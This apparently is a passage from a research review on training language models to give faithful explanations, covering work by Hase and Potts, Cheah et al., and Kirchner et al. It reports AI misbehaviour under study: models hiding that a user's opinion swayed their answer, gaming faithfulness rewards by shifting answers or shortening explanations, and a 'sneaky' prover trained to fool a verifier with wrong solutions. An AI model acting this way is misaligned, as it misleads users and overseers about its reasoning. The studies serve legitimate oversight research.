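In their main experiments, the model answered a two-option question that contained a cue, such as a user's opinion. The simulator read the question, the chain of thought and the answer, and predicted what the model would have answered without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the model had up to ten attempts to rewrite its chain of thought so that the simulator would predict correctly. The researchers then trained the model towards the successful chains of thought and away from the failed ones. They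 penalised the model only for giving a misleading account of whether the cue had mattered, not for following the cue.

In one question, a woman asked whether it was wrong to have eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving for the morning, and added that she thought it wasn't. gpt-oss-120B answered that it was wrong when her opinion was left out, but agreed with her when it was included. Before the special training, the model's chain of thought noted her opinion but justified the answer by calling the offence minor. After the training, the model still agreed with her, but a reader could see why, because its chain of thought argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and then stated that it would adjust its answer to match her view.

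On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts combined these two aspects in a single score:

score = √(share of cue-driven answers detected × (1 − false-alarm rate)).

A model that attributed every answer to the cue would have a false-alarm rate of 100% and score zero. The training raised scores by 31 to 48 percentage points across four sets of questions. It also worked with cues that the model hadn't seen during training, and raised scores far more than instructing models to give faithful explanations did.

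The training usually lowered accuracy on the tasks by only 1 or 2 percentage points, a drop that Hase and Potts think developers could avoid by also rewarding correct answers. With the rewriting step, the chains of thought stayed about the same length, averaging 133 words compared with 137 before. Reinforcement learning without rewriting took about five times as long to reach a similar score and lengthened the chains of thought to 187 words.

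The benefits were much smaller outside these tests. When another model wrote general follow-up questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The score for cues that argue against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect, rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favour of an option rose from 34% to 72%. The researchers trained separate models for planted cues and for general questions, and the gains from one kind of training did not carry over to the other. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained to admit following a user's opinion will also admit relying on an applicant's district.

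This target is harder to game than human approval, because a pleasing explanation isn't rewarded unless the predictions are correct. But a model can also make the predictions correct by changing its answers. On two of the four sets of general questions, the simulator became better at predicting the model's answers even without reading the chain of thought, because the model had become more consistent. Its explanations contributed little to the improvement. A model might also learn to write whatever a particular simulator handles well, so a developer would need to check the results with other simulators and with people. Even perfect predictions wouldn't show that an explanation describes the procedure the model used.

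### Training models to mention what mattered

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used a simpler reward for explanations written after the answer. They inserted a word into a question and checked whether it changed the model's answer. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned a word that had changed the answer or omitted one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise.

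In their illustration, the model has to say why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. It answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the question says that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, the model might answer that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of that second answer should mention the secrecy.

Cheah and colleagues balanced the data so that the inserted word changed the answer in half the cases. A model that always or never mentioned the word would be rewarded half the time. The researchers measured success by how well mentions of the word correlated with its influence, and such a model would show no correlation.

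For inserted words, the training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B, two small open models. If both kinds of mistake were equally common, 0.536 would mean the explanation was correct about the word in roughly 77% of cases, compared with 50% for a model that ignored the word's influence. The paper reports higher figures for planted opinions, 0.664 and 0.607, but prints the same pair for a different training method, so one pair may be a mistake.

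That other method trained the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether the inserted word had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this but still left the word out of their explanations, so the omission was not simply due to a lack of information about what had influenced them. A model may leave out an influence it can detect unless something rewards it for mentioning that influence.

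Cheah and colleagues looked for two ways the models might have gamed the reward. The models had not started copying large parts of the question to make sure they mentioned the word. But their explanations had become shorter, especially when the models judged that the word hadn't mattered. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention something that had no effect, and they also give the reader less information.

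The researchers recorded which words changed the model's answers before training, but did not update those records during training. The model's answers could drift until they fitted the old records, which would raise the score without better disclosure. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend updating the records throughout training. They also did not measure how accurate the models' answers were after training or what people thought of the new explanations. Training on inserted words carried over only weakly to planted opinions in one model, with a correlation of 0.178, and not convincingly in the other.

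### Training a checker against a deceiver

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a language model's solutions easier to check. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones on school-level mathematics problems with known answers. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards in its "helpful" role for right solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions, including the ones that had fooled it, and repeated the process.

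Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small model had judged them during training. By contrast, when training rewarded only correctness, the solutions became harder for people to check.

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, and Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The method also produced a sneaky prover, whose wrong solutions became harder for people to detect as training went on. A developer would have to keep that prover out of use.

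These results are now old, and the problems would be easy for current models. Kenton and colleagues later used a related idea to train self-criticism. Their critic won simply by writing more until they limited its length, so even a reward designed to expose persuasion can reward another form of it.

A sneaky prover is useful because it finds the verifier's weaknesses while the developer can still correct them. But Kirchner and colleagues could correct those weaknesses only because they had the right answers. In research mathematics or medical forecasting, where people most need help with checking, there may be no known answers to train the verifier on.

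The game also rewards solutions that are easy to check, whether or not they describe how the model found the answer. This helps someone deciding whether to accept a proof, but not a loan applicant who wants to know whether her district counted against her, because a verifier can learn to recognize correct proofs without learning why a bank's system refused her.
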